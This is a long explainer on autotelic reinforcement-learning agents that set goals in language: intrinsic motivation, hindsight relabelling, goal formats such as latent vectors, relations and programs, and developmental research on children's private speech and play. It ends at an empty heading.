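# Agents that set their own goals in language

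## What an agent that sets its own goals is, and the parts it needs

An autotelic agent is a learning program or robot that generates, selects and pursues its own goals. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). Most artificial agents learn a task that an engineer chose in advance. An autotelic agent starts without one and builds up skills by setting goals, trying to reach them and checking the outcome. Since about 2020, some of these agents have stated their goals as sentences, such as "grow a red plant", which a person can read and might be able to change. The work grew out of developmental robotics, which models how children learn, and reinforcement learning, which studies learning by trial and error. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveyed work that combines the two fields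 and proposed the adjective "autotelic" for agents of this kind.

### Reward, policy, and why hand-written rewards run out

In reinforcement learning an agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s: the angles of a robot's joints, say, and the positions of the objects on a table. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to that change. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards,

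r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less (or for just as much, if γ = 1). In the ordinary setting, as Colas and colleagues point out, the agent receives these numbers without having access to the function behind them. An engineer wrote R and keeps it outside the agent.

Writing R is often the hard part. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a team that needed five fairly complicated, carefully weighted terms to train a policy that stacks one brick on another. A sparse reward, which marks only success or failure, is much easier to write. But an untrained agent may never succeed by chance, and then every attempt earns the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from.

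That problem arises with just one skill, and a kitchen offers thousands that nobody can list beforehand. Templates can still cover many goals where a program can read off the relevant facts, as it can for an inventory count but not for "fold the laundry". *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines 512 goals for Craftax, a survival game with crafting and dungeons, largely by running through inventory counts, neighbouring blocks and creatures, tools and dungeon levels.

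### Reward from inside the learner

Intrinsic motivation is reward that comes from the learner's own novelty, surprise or progress and not from an outside task. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a pupil who does mathematics homework out of interest, while a classmate with extrinsic motivation does it for the grade. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, sorted the computational versions into types, and Colas and colleagues use two of these to divide the field. In knowledge-based motivation, the agent earns reward for reaching states that are new to it or that its model of the world predicted badly. In competence-based motivation, it earns reward for reaching goals it has set itself, or for getting better at reaching them.

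An agent can make progress in many games with prediction error as its only reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents across 54 environments, most of them Atari games, and rewarded them only with the error of a model that predicts what follows each action. The better-performing version collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though the points played no part in training. The researchers' explanation is that game designers place novelty along the path to winning, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to progress. The result may not carry over to places like kitchens, which aren't laid out that way.

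The standard counter-example is the noisy television, a screen whose picture changes at random. No amount of training will make the next picture predictable, so the prediction error stays high and the agent has an incentive to keep watching. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to find it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changes the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some runs still learned to reach the reward. They note that in a random environment, even an agent with a perfect model of the world gets an expected reward equal to the entropy of what happens next (a measure of its randomness), so it seeks out whatever is most random. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*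 (2017) describes the same trap with leaves moving in a breeze.

An old remedy is to reward an agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself, since noise yields no lasting reduction. But this is hard to implement. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), agents rewarded for raw prediction error failed completely when there was noise. Agents rewarded for the one-step reduction after each update still ended with a worse world model, on average, than agents that explored at random, because the estimate of improvement was noisy and the noisy cells produced spurious reward.

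Another solution is to reward the agent for growing competence. The agent could adopt the goal "make the screen show a boat", but no sequence of actions raises its success rate above chance. It therefore stops earning reward for that goal and does better to practise something else. This only works if the agent has goals and some way to tell that it has reached them.

### What a goal consists of

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The compact representation z_g can be a target position, an image, or a vector that encodes a sentence. The goal-achievement function R_g measures whether or how far a situation meets the goal. A single function R(s, g) can serve for all goals if it takes the goal as an input. In the simplest case, it returns 1 if state s satisfies g and 0 if not, so each goal corresponds to the set of states that satisfy it.

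The policy also takes the goal as an input. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of action a in state s when the current goal is g, so one network can hold many skills. Training raises the expected discounted sum of R(s, g), averaged over the goals sampled during training. Matthews and colleagues draw those goals uniformly from a fixed list, whereas an autotelic agent chooses them itself and may add to the list.

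In many research benchmarks, a goal is a place, such as a pair of coordinates in a maze, and each state achieves exactly one goal. Matthews and colleagues observe that household goals are different, since countless arrangements of a kitchen satisfy "wash up the dishes" and any one arrangement satisfies many goals at once. Sentences are well suited to describing such goals, but they make R harder to compute, because checking whether the agent has succeeded requires understanding the sentence rather than just comparing a distance with a threshold.

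According to Colas and colleagues, both functions give the goal its meaning: R determines what the world looks like when the agent has succeeded, and π determines what the agent does to bring that about. If R is right but π is poor, the agent fails and registers the failure. If R is wrong, the agent may become skilled at something other than what the sentence says, and that skill will still have the sentence as its label. Reading the agent's goals could then mislead someone about what it has learned to do.

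### Hindsight relabelling

When rewards are sparse, most of the agent's attempts fail. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues turned into a widely used method, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another.

Take a row of four switches, all off: 0000. The agent may flip one switch per step, and it receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target, here 1011. It flips the second switch and then the third, the episode ends at 0110, and both rewards are −1. As practice for 1011 the episode is useless. Now store a second copy in which the target reads 0110. The second flip reaches the target and earns 0, and the agent has an example of how to get from 0100 to 0110. The switch is legitimate because the goal influenced only the agent's choice of actions. The switches would have responded in the same way whatever the target. (The learning algorithm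 does have to be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.)

With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible rows, so blind search quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 switches, or about eight thousand rows. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it for 50 switches, or about a million billion rows. Relabelling helps partly because the network learns across goals, so after enough relabelled examples it can reach targets it has never reached before.

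Relabelling has two requirements that are met automatically in the switches example. First, the agent must be able to compute the reward for a goal it was not pursuing, so the reward function can no longer be available only to the engineer. Second, there must be a way to identify a goal that the final state satisfies. With switches, the final state can itself serve as the goal. With language goals, a person or a program must write a true sentence about the final state, such as "the cup is lying on its side by the sink". Much of the work on language goals is about who or what provides that sentence.

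Matthews and colleagues avoid choosing a substitute goal by updating the agent on every goal at once. Their network outputs values for all 512 Craftax goals in a single pass, which reduces speed by 34% compared with training on one goal. Copying each attempt 512 times would be 264 times slower than their method. But the approach requires a finite list of goals fixed in advance, which an agent that keeps inventing new goals in language does not have.

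Randomness can also make relabelling misleading. If the agent changes the channel and a boat happens to appear, relabelling records a success at "make the screen show a boat", and the agent may wrongly conclude that it can reliably make a boat appear.

### The working loop

These parts work together in a cycle of six steps: represent, generate, select, attempt, judge, and learn. Colas and colleagues give a version of this cycle in pseudocode. As an example, consider a simulated robot in a kitchen that goes through the cycle once with the goal "put the cup in the sink."

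To *represent* the goal, the agent turns the sentence into a vector that its policy can take as input. Ideally, the vector for "put the cup in the sink" lies near the one for "put the plate in the sink", so that practice on cups helps with plates.

The step that *generates* goals adds the sentence to the agent's stock. The sentence may have come from a social partner, a person or program that watches the agent and describes what it did. IMAGINE (2020) started from such descriptions and recombined them into new sentences. Or a pretrained language model may have proposed the goal after reading a description of the kitchen, as in ELLM (2023).

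Next the agent must *select* a goal. Suppose its goals also include "touch the cup", at which it succeeds 98 times in 100, and "wash the cup", at which it has never succeeded. It succeeds at the sink goal one time in five, so that goal is probably the best use of the next few minutes. An agent can choose based on its learning progress, which is the recent change in its success rate on each goal. OMNI (2023) also uses a language model to estimate which tasks people would find interesting.

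In the *attempt*, the agent runs the policy π(a | s, g) for a limited number of steps. The gripper closes on the cup, carries it across the worktop and lets go too early, so the cup lands on the draining board.

R(s, g) then has to determine whether the goal has been met. It should return 0 for a cup on the draining board and 1 for a cup in the sink, whether the cup is upright, on its side, or under a pile of spoons. If it wrongly returns 1 for the draining board, the agent will become very good at putting cups there while its records show growing mastery of "put the cup in the sink", and no other part of the loop can catch the mistake.

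To *learn*, the agent stores the attempt and updates its policy on it. If it has some source for the sentence "put the cup on the draining board", it relabels a copy of the attempt with that sentence and updates the policy on that version too. It also revises its estimate of how good it is at the sink goal. More elaborate agents use the same experience to improve the representation, the judge and the selection rule.

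Few systems learn all of this. Colas and colleagues call an architecture autotelic if the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the representations, the list of possible goals and the reward functions. For example, AGENT57, an Atari-playing program, picks at the start of each episode how much weight to give curiosity against game score. Its designers never spoke of goals, but Colas and colleagues count it as autotelic if one treats the weighting as a goal and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent. Knowing that an agent is autotelic is therefore less useful than knowing which of the six steps it performs for itself.

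### Following instructions, and being open-ended

An agent that follows instructions may have exactly the same policy π(a | s, g) as an autotelic agent. But a person gives it the goal g, and an engineer usually supplies the reward function R, so it only has to pursue the goal. An autotelic agent also chooses the goal and judges the result. Breaking a user's request into smaller steps does not make an agent autotelic in any interesting sense, because the steps still serve the user's goal. An agent can also combine the two approaches. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent that consulted only itself would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They recommend agents that choose their own goals but let a teacher influence the choice. Their model is guided play in children's education, which falls between free play and direct instruction.

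An agent that chooses its own goals is not necessarily open-ended. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended for an observer if, after any point in time, it eventually produces something that observer considers new. An agent that forever picks from the same twenty goals is autotelic but not open-ended. An agent that counts upward forever meets the definition if the observer considers each number new, and Sigaud and colleagues accept that such trivial cases call for further conditions.

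*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that the novelty be learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's expected error in predicting the system's T-th product after studying the first t. The system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable. It is novel if, for any fixed t, there is always a later product with a higher error. It is learnable if studying more of the history lowers the error on a given product: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. The television is not open-ended by this definition either. If it shows steady white noise, the observer soon learns the statistics and novelty stops. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, novelty continues, but studying the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

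Both definitions assume unlimited time, which no experiment has, so Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, where novelty began to level off after about a month. Claims that an agent is open-ended are best read as claims about how long it kept producing things that were new and could be learned from.

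### From exploring robots to language models

This line of research began in robotics with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a drive that pushes a robot towards the situations in which it makes the most learning progress. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner presented it in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). SAGG-RIAC (2013) moved the exploration from situations to goals, and the IMGEP family (2017) generalised the scheme. CURIOUS (2019) added deep reinforcement learning, and IMAGINE (2020) and DECSTR (2021) added language. ELLM, OMNI and LMA3 (all 2023) used pretrained language models. By 2025 the language model had become the agent itself, and *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* had one propose its own tasks and keep its memory in files. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines whether agents invent tasks without being prompted to.

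## Goals written as sentences, compared with states, images, latent vectors and programs

Most goal-setting agents before 2020 wrote their goals in formats other than sentences. The format limits which outcomes an agent can aim for and determines how it finds new goals and checks them. The goal "put the cup on the shelf" looks different in each format.

### Coordinates and photographs

The simplest format is a target state vector, here three numbers for where the cup should end up. Colas and colleagues, in their survey, give the usual success test:

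R(s, z_g) = 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε, and 0 otherwise.

The function φ extracts the relevant features (the cup's position), D is a distance, and ε is a tolerance, such as two centimetres. The agent gets a new goal by drawing another point from a region an engineer has defined, such as everywhere the gripper can reach.

Coordinates are precise, but they cover only what someone chose to measure, and a fixed-length vector built for one cup can't describe a second. They are also too specific. Someone who wants the cup on the shelf would accept thousands of positions, but the vector specifies only one, so a cup ten centimetres to the left counts as a failure.

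A goal can be an image, such as a photograph of the cup on the shelf. This requires no position sensor, and the image stays the same size however many objects are in the scene. But the photograph also specifies the spoons, the curtains and the light. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) points out that comparing it with the camera's current view pixel by pixel works badly, because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images. Moving a white cup in front of a white wall may change fewer pixels than a passing shadow. The robot also needs a source of new photographs, preferably of things it hasn't done yet.

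### Latent vectors

Nair and colleagues dealt with both problems by compressing images into short "latent" vectors. Their method, RIG, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder q(z | s) turns an image s into a distribution over vectors z, and the decoder p(s | z) turns a vector back into an image. Training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, weighted by β, penalises encodings that deviate from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p(z), called the prior, so a vector drawn at random from the prior should decode into a plausible image. The agent can therefore draw a vector z_g as a goal and compute its reward as −‖z − z_g‖, where z encodes the current camera image. It can also relabel old attempts with newly drawn goal vectors.

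Nair and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with camera images as the only input. The arm learned to reach target positions from about 10,000 samples, or roughly an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck to the place shown in a photograph took about 25,000 samples. Over 15 trials, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for an agent that used hindsight relabelling with pixel distance.

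The method's weakness is that it rarely produces new kinds of goals. The autoencoder learns to reproduce images the robot has already collected, at first by moving at random, so vectors drawn from the prior mostly decode into similar images. If the cup has never left the worktop, the robot is unlikely to draw a vector that decodes into an image of the cup on the shelf. RIG retrains the autoencoder on newer images as the robot improves, but this widens the range of goals only after the robot has reached new situations some other way. Colas and colleagues describe such agents as confined to the convex hull of the goals they have encountered, which is roughly the set of blends of those goals.

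A goal can resemble past experience and still be impossible. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) notes that goals drawn from the prior can be physically implausible or out of reach. For example, a blend of "cup on the table" and "cup in the gripper" might show half a cup in each place.

Goals built from a grammar are not tied to past images in this way. An agent that knows "put the plate on the shelf" and "put the cup in the sink" can write "put the cup on the shelf" even if it has never seen a cup on a shelf. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that recombines sentences like this. It too produces impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp", but a person can read that goal and see what is wrong with it. IMAGINE can still use only words it has already encountered.

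There is another way to obtain latent goals, known as skill discovery. The agent draws a code z, say a number from 1 to 50, and acts. A second network, the discriminator, then tries to guess z from the states the agent visited, and the agent earns more reward the easier its code is to guess. In the survey's notation, this maximises

I(Z, S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

the variety of the codes minus the remaining uncertainty about the code once the states are known. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the agent ends up with skills that lead to different places. But no code has a meaning in advance. Skill 17 may turn out to put the cup on the shelf, or all fifty skills may be distinguishable ways of waving the arm. Someone has to watch them to find out.

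### Symbolic relations between language and control

A symbolic goal describes the scene as a list of true and false relations, such as above(cup, shelf) = 1. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECSTR, an agent that uses this format to control a simulated robot arm with three blocks. Nine yes-or-no values record whether the blocks in each of the three pairs are close together and, for each of the six ordered pairs, whether the first block is above the second. Of the 512 possible combinations, the agent can physically reach 35, including stacks and pyramids. The agent succeeds when the current values match the goal exactly.

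DECSTR picks its goals only from combinations it has already encountered, so it is no more inventive than an image-based agent. Its format also requires a value for every relation, even irrelevant ones. In the cup example, a goal would have to specify where every spoon belongs. Engineers would also have to add a new relation before the agent could aim for a clean cup.

The relations are most useful as a layer between words and movement. DECSTR first practises without language. A simulated social partner then describes changes in the scene using 102 simple sentences, such as "get red above green", and a generator learns to turn a sentence and the current arrangement into arrangements that satisfy the sentence. For each pair of sentence and starting arrangement, the 5,000 training examples contained on average only 3.4 of the 16.7 compatible arrangements. The generator found between 90% and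 95% of the compatible arrangements, even for sentences absent from its training data. If the agent fails to reach one arrangement, it can sample another and try again.

Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent that took the 102 sentences directly as goals. They gave that agent the same learning algorithm and a perfect reward function. It followed 76% of instructions, and extra attempts didn't help, because it always moved blocks together or apart successfully but consistently failed to stack them. DECSTR followed 89% at the first attempt and 99% within five. Given a series of random instructions, DECSTR completed an average of 14.9 in a row, compared with 3.0 for the direct agent.

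Another version kept the two stages but replaced the relations with target coordinates for the blocks. It learned faster, reaching 95% success on the 35 arrangements after 708,000 episodes against DECSTR's 1,238,000. Akakzia and colleagues attribute this to relabelling, which provides a denser learning signal when targets are continuous. However, DECSTR moved the blocks 26 cm less and finished 13 steps sooner on average, because it could use whichever placement was easiest.

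The coordinate version did very badly at language. Its generator found at most 6% of the valid arrangements, and none for sentences missing from the training data. Some of this may be due to the training method rather than the format. Akakzia and colleagues trained the generator with a squared-error loss, which favours the average of several good placements, even though that average can be a bad placement. Still, the gap is large. In this small world, coordinates made movement easier to learn, but goals were much easier to connect with words when they were written as relations.

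During DECSTR's training, the partner set up a stack of blocks at the start of 30% of episodes and put a block in the gripper in half of them. Without this help, the agent did significantly worse.

### What a sentence gains by leaving things out

The goal "put the cup on the shelf" allows any position on the shelf, any orientation of the cup and any state of the rest of the kitchen. Either the environment or a trained classifier has to judge, yes or no, whether the situation fits the words. Two studies from 2022 measured how much this abstraction helps exploration. In nearly all the experiments, the agents also had an outside task, so the results mainly concern language as a guide to exploration rather than fully autotelic learning.

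*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) adapts AMIGo, a method in which a teacher network proposes goals to a student network. The teacher earns reward when the student reaches a goal but takes more than a certain number of steps to do so, and this threshold rises as the student improves. In the original method a goal is a square on the map, (x, y), while in the new version, L-AMIGo, it is a message that the game emits, such as "open the red door", and the student succeeds when that exact message appears. The paper also extends NovelD, which rewards an agent for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones, by adding a bonus for unfamiliar messages.

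Across 13 tasks in two families of grid games, with five runs per task, language raised average performance by 47% for AMIGo and 85% for NovelD. The advantage generally grew with the size of the map, because larger maps have many more states but hardly any more messages. Part of the gain over AMIGo comes from goals that a pair of coordinates can't express, such as "zap the wand". But AMIGo beat L-AMIGo in the medium version of a task that involves a wand, though AMIGo learned nothing in the hard version.

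In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for finding scenes with novel captions instead of novel images. The agents explored three-dimensional simulations, where the same object looks different from every angle. A television showing static gets the caption "a TV with no signal" whatever the pattern, so an agent soon stops earning rewards for watching it, though a television that keeps changing channel could still earn new captions. In a simulated city, where novelty was the only reward, agents that used captions from the simulator covered up to three times as much ground as agents that used visual features. When no captions were available, an image encoder pretrained on captioned photographs still doubled the coverage.

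Each study included a control that removed part of what language contributes, and the results seem to conflict at first. Mu and colleagues replaced every message with an arbitrary number, and the agents still did quite well. L-AMIGo scored 32% higher with words than with numbers, while the NovelD variant showed no significant difference. Tam and colleagues reassigned captions so that each one covered scenes with similar low-level visual features and stayed about as frequent as before. Their agents learned a simple lifting task but failed at placing and finding objects.

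Replacing "open the red door" with a number still groups together every situation in which a red door opens, and removes only the resemblance between "red door" and "blue door". Reassigning captions destroys the grouping itself. Most of the benefit of language in these experiments therefore seems to come from how it groups situations, with a smaller and less reliable contribution from the relations between words.

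Abstract goals leave out detail. A cup balanced on the edge of the shelf satisfies "put the cup on the shelf" as well as one pushed safely to the back. Adding "four centimetres from the left end, with the handle towards the wall" amounts to writing a coordinate vector in words, and it still leaves out how hard to grip and when to let go. Neither 2022 study tested fine motor control. The closest evidence is that Mu and colleagues got worse results when they dropped NovelD's original bonus for new states and rewarded only new messages. Messages can be rare, so the agent needs some other reward for exploring until it triggers one.

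### Goals as programs

A program can be as abstract as a sentence and also compute the reward. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, and then translated 98 of these games by hand into a small programming language. In a simplified version of their notation, the cup goal might read:

```
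(then
  (once (agent_holds cup))
  (once (and (on shelf cup)
             (not (agent_holds cup)))))
```

An interpreter runs a goal program over the sequence of states and actions and awards points whenever the pattern described in the program occurs. It can therefore check goals that depend on more than one state, such as "put the cup on the shelf twice" or "carry it there without dropping it". A sentence can express these goals too, but whatever judges success would need to remember earlier states and actions.

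A program also checks only the conditions written into it. Without the `not` clause, the agent could score by holding the cup against the shelf and never letting go. The approach depends on being able to compute `on` and `agent_holds`, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with a camera in a real kitchen.

Writing the games as programs let Davidson and colleagues count the structures in them. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People mostly recombined a few common structures and added something of their own. They also took physics into account, as several games involved throwing balls or stacking blocks but none involved stacking balls.

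The researchers then built a model to generate new games. It scores a program g as f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) lists 89 features of the program. Training sets the weights θ so that human games score higher than randomly damaged copies of them. An evolutionary search mutates and recombines programs, keeping the best one it finds for each of 2,000 combinations of characteristics. Participants had invented games for only some of these combinations.

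One hundred new participants rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. Generated games that matched a human game's characteristics received ratings statistically indistinguishable from those of real games on all seven measures, including fun, creativity and human-likeness. Games without a human counterpart scored about 1.4 points lower than real ones for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and about a point lower for fun and for being understandable. Davidson and colleagues note that the parts of these games made sense individually but sometimes didn't fit together. Games that the model scored higher also tended to be rated less creative. Being able to express new goals in a language therefore doesn't guarantee good ones, and this model's games were most convincing when they were close to the human examples.

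Some goals are hard to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues excluded games that were too vague to translate, and they see no obvious program for "I want to do well in school". They leave training agents on such goals to future work. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* takes a step in that direction by having a language model write the reward code, though its results are preliminary.

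### Which format suits which world

Coordinates suit a workcell where engineers know every part in advance and an error of a centimetre matters. Latent vectors suit a robot with a camera, no other sensors, and a tabletop small enough that random movement already produces most of the outcomes worth pursuing. If the objects are fixed and only their arrangement matters, a short list of relations between them is easier to connect to instructions than coordinates or latent vectors. Programs are the strongest option in a simulator or a game that exposes its state, because they can express sequences and scores and need no separate judge of success.

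Sentences are the best goal format for a household robot, provided there is a reliable way to check whether a goal has been met. They can describe new objects as the household acquires them and wishes that nobody listed beforehand. However, they guide finger movements poorly, so the robot probably also needs a more detailed format between the sentences and its movements. DECSTR uses relations between objects for this.

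## How children use language to set goals for themselves

Researchers who build agents with language goals have borrowed many of their arguments from developmental psychology. Young children often talk aloud to no one in particular while they play or work on a puzzle. Psychologists have debated the purpose of this talk for about a century, and some think children use it to direct their own actions. Agents such as IMAGINE follow that model.

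### Piaget and Vygotsky on talking to oneself

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described this talk in the 1920s and called it egocentric speech. He thought young children cannot yet take a listener's point of view, so they don't adapt their words to anyone. On this account, the talk does nothing for the child and fades as the child learns to converse.

Lev Vygotsky, in *Thinking and Speaking* (1934), concluded instead that speech begins as a way of dealing with other people. A parent says "now find the corner piece", later the child says it aloud while working alone, and eventually the child only thinks it. Psychologists now call the second stage private speech and the third inner speech. To test the idea, Vygotsky and his colleagues organised children's activities much as Piaget had but added obstacles. A child about to draw would find there was no paper, or no pencil of the right colour.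 Egocentric speech rose to almost double Piaget's figure for children of the same age. This suggests that the talk was not only a failure to consider the listener, since a missing pencil shouldn't have much effect on that.

Piaget (1962) later conceded that his early work had focused too much on the linguistic side of thinking, but he still held that egocentrism affects how people speak. His example was a new lecturer whose students can't follow him because he considers only his own point of view. Piaget may well be right, but a child's talk could still help the child.

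Vygotsky called the whole process internalisation. The child gradually takes over planning that an adult used to do, and the wording shrinks to something like notes because the speaker already knows the topic. The behaviourist John B. Watson, by contrast, explained silent thought as speech that had only grown quieter. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of the research, reports that private speech appears at age two or three, peaks at about five and then gives way to whispering and muttering. Some adults still talk to themselves when they need to concentrate.

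Help from adults matters most in what Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a child can do with help but not yet alone. A four-year-old who can't finish a jigsaw may manage it if someone suggests starting with the edges. The zone moves as the child learns, so the helper has to keep adjusting. Sigaud and colleagues note that tutors also spend much of their effort drawing the child into the task, keeping the child on it and limiting frustration. Often this means keeping the child on the tutor's goal rather than the child's own. Vygotsky's theory therefore explains how children learn to carry out goals that adults set more directly than it explains how they invent goals.

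### Does the talk help?

Fernyhough and Fradley (2005), in *Private speech on an executive task*, gave 46 five- and six-year-olds the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves pieces between pegs to match a target arrangement. The children attempted four puzzles of increasing difficulty in each of two sessions. They talked to themselves most on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and rarely on very easy or very hard ones. Fernyhough and Fradley suggest that children have already internalised the guidance they need for easy puzzles, and that talking doesn't help with puzzles far beyond their ability. Vygotsky's claim that children talk more on harder tasks therefore seems to hold only up to a certain difficulty, which is roughly where the zone of proximal development would end.

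A child might talk to herself because a puzzle is hard, even if talking doesn't help her solve it. Psychologists test whether it helps by blocking speech, having people repeat something irrelevant, such as the days of the week, while they work on a task. A comparison group taps a foot, which is also distracting but leaves them free to talk. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, children solved fewer Tower of London puzzles when they couldn't talk to themselves, and the drop was larger for those who normally used more private speech. This was evident only when the experimenters had told the children to plan ahead.

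The effect of blocking speech depends on the task. In another experiment in the review, it strongly reduced children's ability to hold information in memory while working, moderately reduced their ability to switch between rules, and made little difference to selective attention. The evidence on planning in adults is inconsistent. One team found that adults needed more moves to solve a tower puzzle when their speech was blocked, while another found no effect. Adults may solve these puzzles by picturing them. They seem to use inner speech to remind themselves what to do next, since blocking it made switching between tasks harder when the cue was the letter S, but not when it was the whole word SHAPE.

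Inner speech is also hard to measure, since a silent child may be using it all the time and a talkative one may not have internalised much yet. *The Emergence of Inner Speech and Its Measurement in Atypically Developing Children* (Vissers, Tomas and Law, 2020) describes its development as still poorly understood, partly because the tasks used with adults are too demanding for children. Children can hold speech sounds in mind from perhaps 18 months, before private speech begins, so private speech can't be a precondition for all verbal thinking.

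In these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal, either as an arrangement to copy or as a rule to follow. The results are decent evidence that language helps children plan and remember what they are doing, but not that children need language to come up with a goal.

### Words that group things, and patterns with slots

Language could help children invent goals by giving them categories. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) repeats an earlier description of words as "invitations to form categories". In a typical experiment, an infant of about a year handles several toy animals while an adult calls each one by the same made-up noun. The infant then gets a choice between another toy animal and something else, such as a toy car. Infants who heard the noun tend to show more interest in the car than infants who didn't, which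 suggests that the noun led them to group the animals. A child with a category of animals could form a goal about all of them, such as putting every animal to bed, but these experiments don't test whether children form such goals.

Sigaud and colleagues also cite more extreme cases. Deaf children without access to a full sign language and children abandoned in Romanian orphanages showed weaker abstract thinking and were less able to simulate situations mentally. The orphanage children had missed far more than language, so their case is weak evidence about the effects of language in particular. The deaf children are a better comparison, although they had also missed many ordinary exchanges with adults.

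Language also lets children describe things that have never happened. According to construction grammar, a speaker's grammar consists of learned pairings of form and meaning, from single words up to whole sentence patterns. In the usage-based version, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello applied to children, a child builds these patterns from specific phrases rather than starting with general rules about subjects and verbs. A child who hears "throw the ball" and "throw the block" stores the pattern "throw ___", with a slot that accepts other words, and can then say "throw the spoon" without having heard it. Later the child notices that "throw ___" and "kick ___" behave alike and forms a more general pattern. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition object that children's grammar is abstract much earlier than this account allows.

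On either view, a three-year-old can say "put the shoe in the fridge" and then do it. IMAGINE's word substitution is a much simpler version of this process. But construction grammar is a theory of how children learn to talk, and it doesn't cover how often they come up with goals this way.

### Goals that children invent in play

Many psychologists treat play as an efficient way to gather information, and children do explore more when they are uncertain. But children at play also make things harder for themselves, for example by crossing a room without touching the floor. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) tested whether this is typical of play.

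In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds had to fetch a pencil or some stickers. Some pencils stood in a cup within easy reach, and others hung high on the wall. The stickers were in a box in the middle of the carpet, and a winding path of dots led to it. Each child did one task as a favour to the experimenter and the other as a game. Only 18% went to unnecessary effort when helping, compared with 66% when playing. Of the 12 playing children who took a roundabout route to the stickers, 11 kept to the path, so they weren't acting at random. One child went round it five times, and another walked it backwards.

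Chu and Schulz then had children search for a ball or for a button that played music. The ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or in a set of twelve, and children could look for the button on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. Among four- and five-year-olds, 23% started with the larger set when they needed the ball or the music for something, compared with 60% when the search was a game of hide-and-seek. In a replication, also with 40 children, the figures were 25% and 75%. Most of the children knew which search was easier, including about two thirds of those who chose the harder one in play. The 29 three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set in both conditions, and as a group they couldn't say which was easier.

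One weakness of these experiments is that the search game always came second, so some children may have wanted a change. The researchers also chose the target and built in the options that took extra effort, so the children mostly invented new ways to reach someone else's goal. In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (2021) observed 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight in free play. Both groups invented many different goals and went to extra effort to pursue them without any external reward. The sample of children is small, but the result supports the view that people create goals in play as well as pursue them.

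This is hard to explain with theories in which the reward for exploring is always information or improvement. A five-year-old probably doesn't learn much about stickers or walking on the fifth trip round a carpet, although other research finds that people are sensitive to their own learning progress. Chu and Schulz propose that the reward in play comes from thinking rather than learning. Children set themselves an artificial problem and solve it efficiently, which may lead them to plans they would never have tried otherwise. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) adds that even a foolish or unachievable goal has structure that a person can use to generate and evaluate ideas, and that those ideas may still be useful after the goal is given up. A child who fails to build a ladder to the moon may still learn how to brace a ladder. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments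 measured what children chose to do, not whether it made them more inventive later.

### Goals without sentences

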